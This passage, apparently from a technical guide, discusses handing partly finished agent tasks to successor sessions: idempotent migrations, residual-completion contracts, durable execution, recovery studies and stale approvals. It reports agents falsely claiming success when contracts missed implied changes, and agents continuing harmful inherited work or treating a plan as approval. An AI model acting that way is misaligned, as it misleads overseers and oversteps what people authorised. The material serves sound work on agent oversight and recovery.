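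The "Z" serves as an idempotency key. Without it, the agent couldn't tell a converted 12:00 from an unconverted one and would have to compare every booking with the backup.

Repairing the database doesn't correct emails customers have already received. If the app read the converted times as local time, some reminders may have given the wrong hour. The agent can find those reminders in the email provider's records and prepare a correction, but a person should decide whether to send it.

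### Fixing what remains before the successor begins

Session 12 had to preserve the 2,600 converted bookings and finish the rest. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) developed a general method for this in *Do Not Restart*. They call it residual completion, and it applies when one model takes over a partly finished task from another.

In one example, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice and send the receipt. The agent picks an invoice, the user confirms it, and the payment goes through. A second model then takes over. It must not pay again or switch to another invoice, and it can't report success because nobody has sent the receipt.

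Before the successor proposes anything, the system writes a contract listing what is fixed (the confirmed invoice and the payment) and what remains (sending the receipt). It builds this contract from the request, the earlier steps and the records returned by the outside services, and the successor can't change it. The successor then plans all the remaining work, on a copy of the environment if possible. The system compares the complete plan with the contract before allowing any live change. It rejects a plan that repeats the payment or leaves out the receipt, and it accepts a step as done only when a live record confirms it.

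Checking the whole plan first matters because a check on each separate action can stop a second payment but can't detect a missing action. If a live step fails, the system stops without undoing the earlier steps, and a later attempt needs a new contract based on the new state.

Deng and colleagues tested the method on five sets of tasks. A cheap model, GPT-5.4-mini, began each task, and the stronger GPT-5.5 took over where needed. On average they completed 70.8% of tasks, compared with 69.6% when GPT-5.5 did everything, at about a third of the cost. Much of the saving simply comes from using a cheaper model for the early steps. A comparison of different handoffs between the same two models says more about the contract:

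| How GPT-5.5 took over | Tasks completed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 58.9% | $68.82 |
| With a contract, checking each action | 62.1% | $47.06 |
| With a contract and a complete plan, without the final checks | 65.4% | $45.25 |
| Full method | 70.8% | $38.80 |

The method depends on a complete contract. In an audit, the contracts listed 62 of the 68 lasting changes that the tasks required and omitted six that the requests only implied. Later checks stopped four of those six cases, but the other two ended with a false report of success. The experiments covered only handoffs within a single task, so they don't show how well a contract would work after eleven sessions.

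### Surviving a crash without being correct

Some harnesses can resume automatically. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes durable execution, in which the system records the result of each step that interacts with the outside world. After a crash, the program runs again, skips the completed steps and rebuilds its state from the record. An agent that orders parts for a factory can therefore wait two days for a manager's approval and three weeks for delivery, even if its process restarts in between.

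Prakash stresses that durable execution doesn't guarantee a correct result. The agent may not see the outcome of an action, and conditions can change while it waits. For example, the supplier may raise the price after the agent places the order. In the booking app, durable execution might have resumed the migration without anyone's help. But if the script had used the wrong time zone, the resumed migration would have converted all the bookings to the wrong time.

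Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, looked for public evidence of how recovery works in practice in 50 systems: 26 coding harnesses, 12 other programs that run agents over long periods, and 12 research prototypes. The study found 128 reports of someone using a recovery mechanism in real work, with at most one report for each mechanism in each system. The run recovered fully in 19 reports, partially in 54, and not at all in 45, and the outcome was unclear in 10.

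Resuming from a checkpoint led to full recovery in only one of 27 reports. Typically, users had to delete leftover lock files by hand first, or the session came back without its settings. Undoing changes led to full recovery in only one of 15 reports. One user of the coding tool Aider undid a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted work. Logs worked better because they helped people find and repair the problem. Of 25 reports, seven ended in full recovery and none in outright failure.

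For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users was GitHub issues, which people mostly write when something breaks, so these figures don't mean that resuming works only 4% of the time. The comparison between mechanisms may also be skewed, since people tend to mention a log when it has helped them. The reports show which faults occur, so a team could use them to decide what to test in its own harness.

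The finding about outside actions depends less on how often users complain. None of the 38 harnesses and other programs in practical use offered a way to compensate for an agent's actions in outside systems. Researchers had tested this in three prototypes, but Hapuarachchi found no report of anyone using them in real work. For now, developers have to plan any refunds or corrections themselves.

### An inherited plan is not permission

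The agent in session 10 evidently meant to run the migration, and its plan may have said so. The agent in session 12 still asked a developer, because a plan to run the migration doesn't show that anyone approved it. Agents can easily mistake a plan for approval. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* that agents often continued harmful work when they inherited it as a task already under way.

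A real approval can also be too old or too narrow. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examines how eight agents in practical use store a user's approval and apply it later without asking again. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) reviews 17 published security warnings about products that had an approval or a policy but caused lasting effects outside its scope. In five, the approval stayed in force after something it depended on, such as a script or a setting, had changed. Restoring a checkpoint doesn't remove the problem, because even a correct restoration can bring back permissions without the conditions that justified them (*Safe to Resume?*, 2026).

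Before taking a consequential step, the successor should confirm who approved it, exactly what they approved and whether the approval still holds. Consequential steps include payments, messages to customers, deletions and changes to live data, but usually not reading a file or running a test in a disposable copy.

Asking for approval before every command would waste people's time and might teach them to approve without reading. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests reusing an approval while its conditions hold and asking again only when the agent needs to go beyond it. For the migration, the developer approved running one version of the script on the live database during a ten-minute pause. If the script stops halfway, the agent in session 12 can restart it within those ten minutes. If the agent has to edit the script or needs a longer pause, it should ask again. If session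 12 ends before the script is run, the agent in session 13 should check with the developer before using the approval it finds in the notes.
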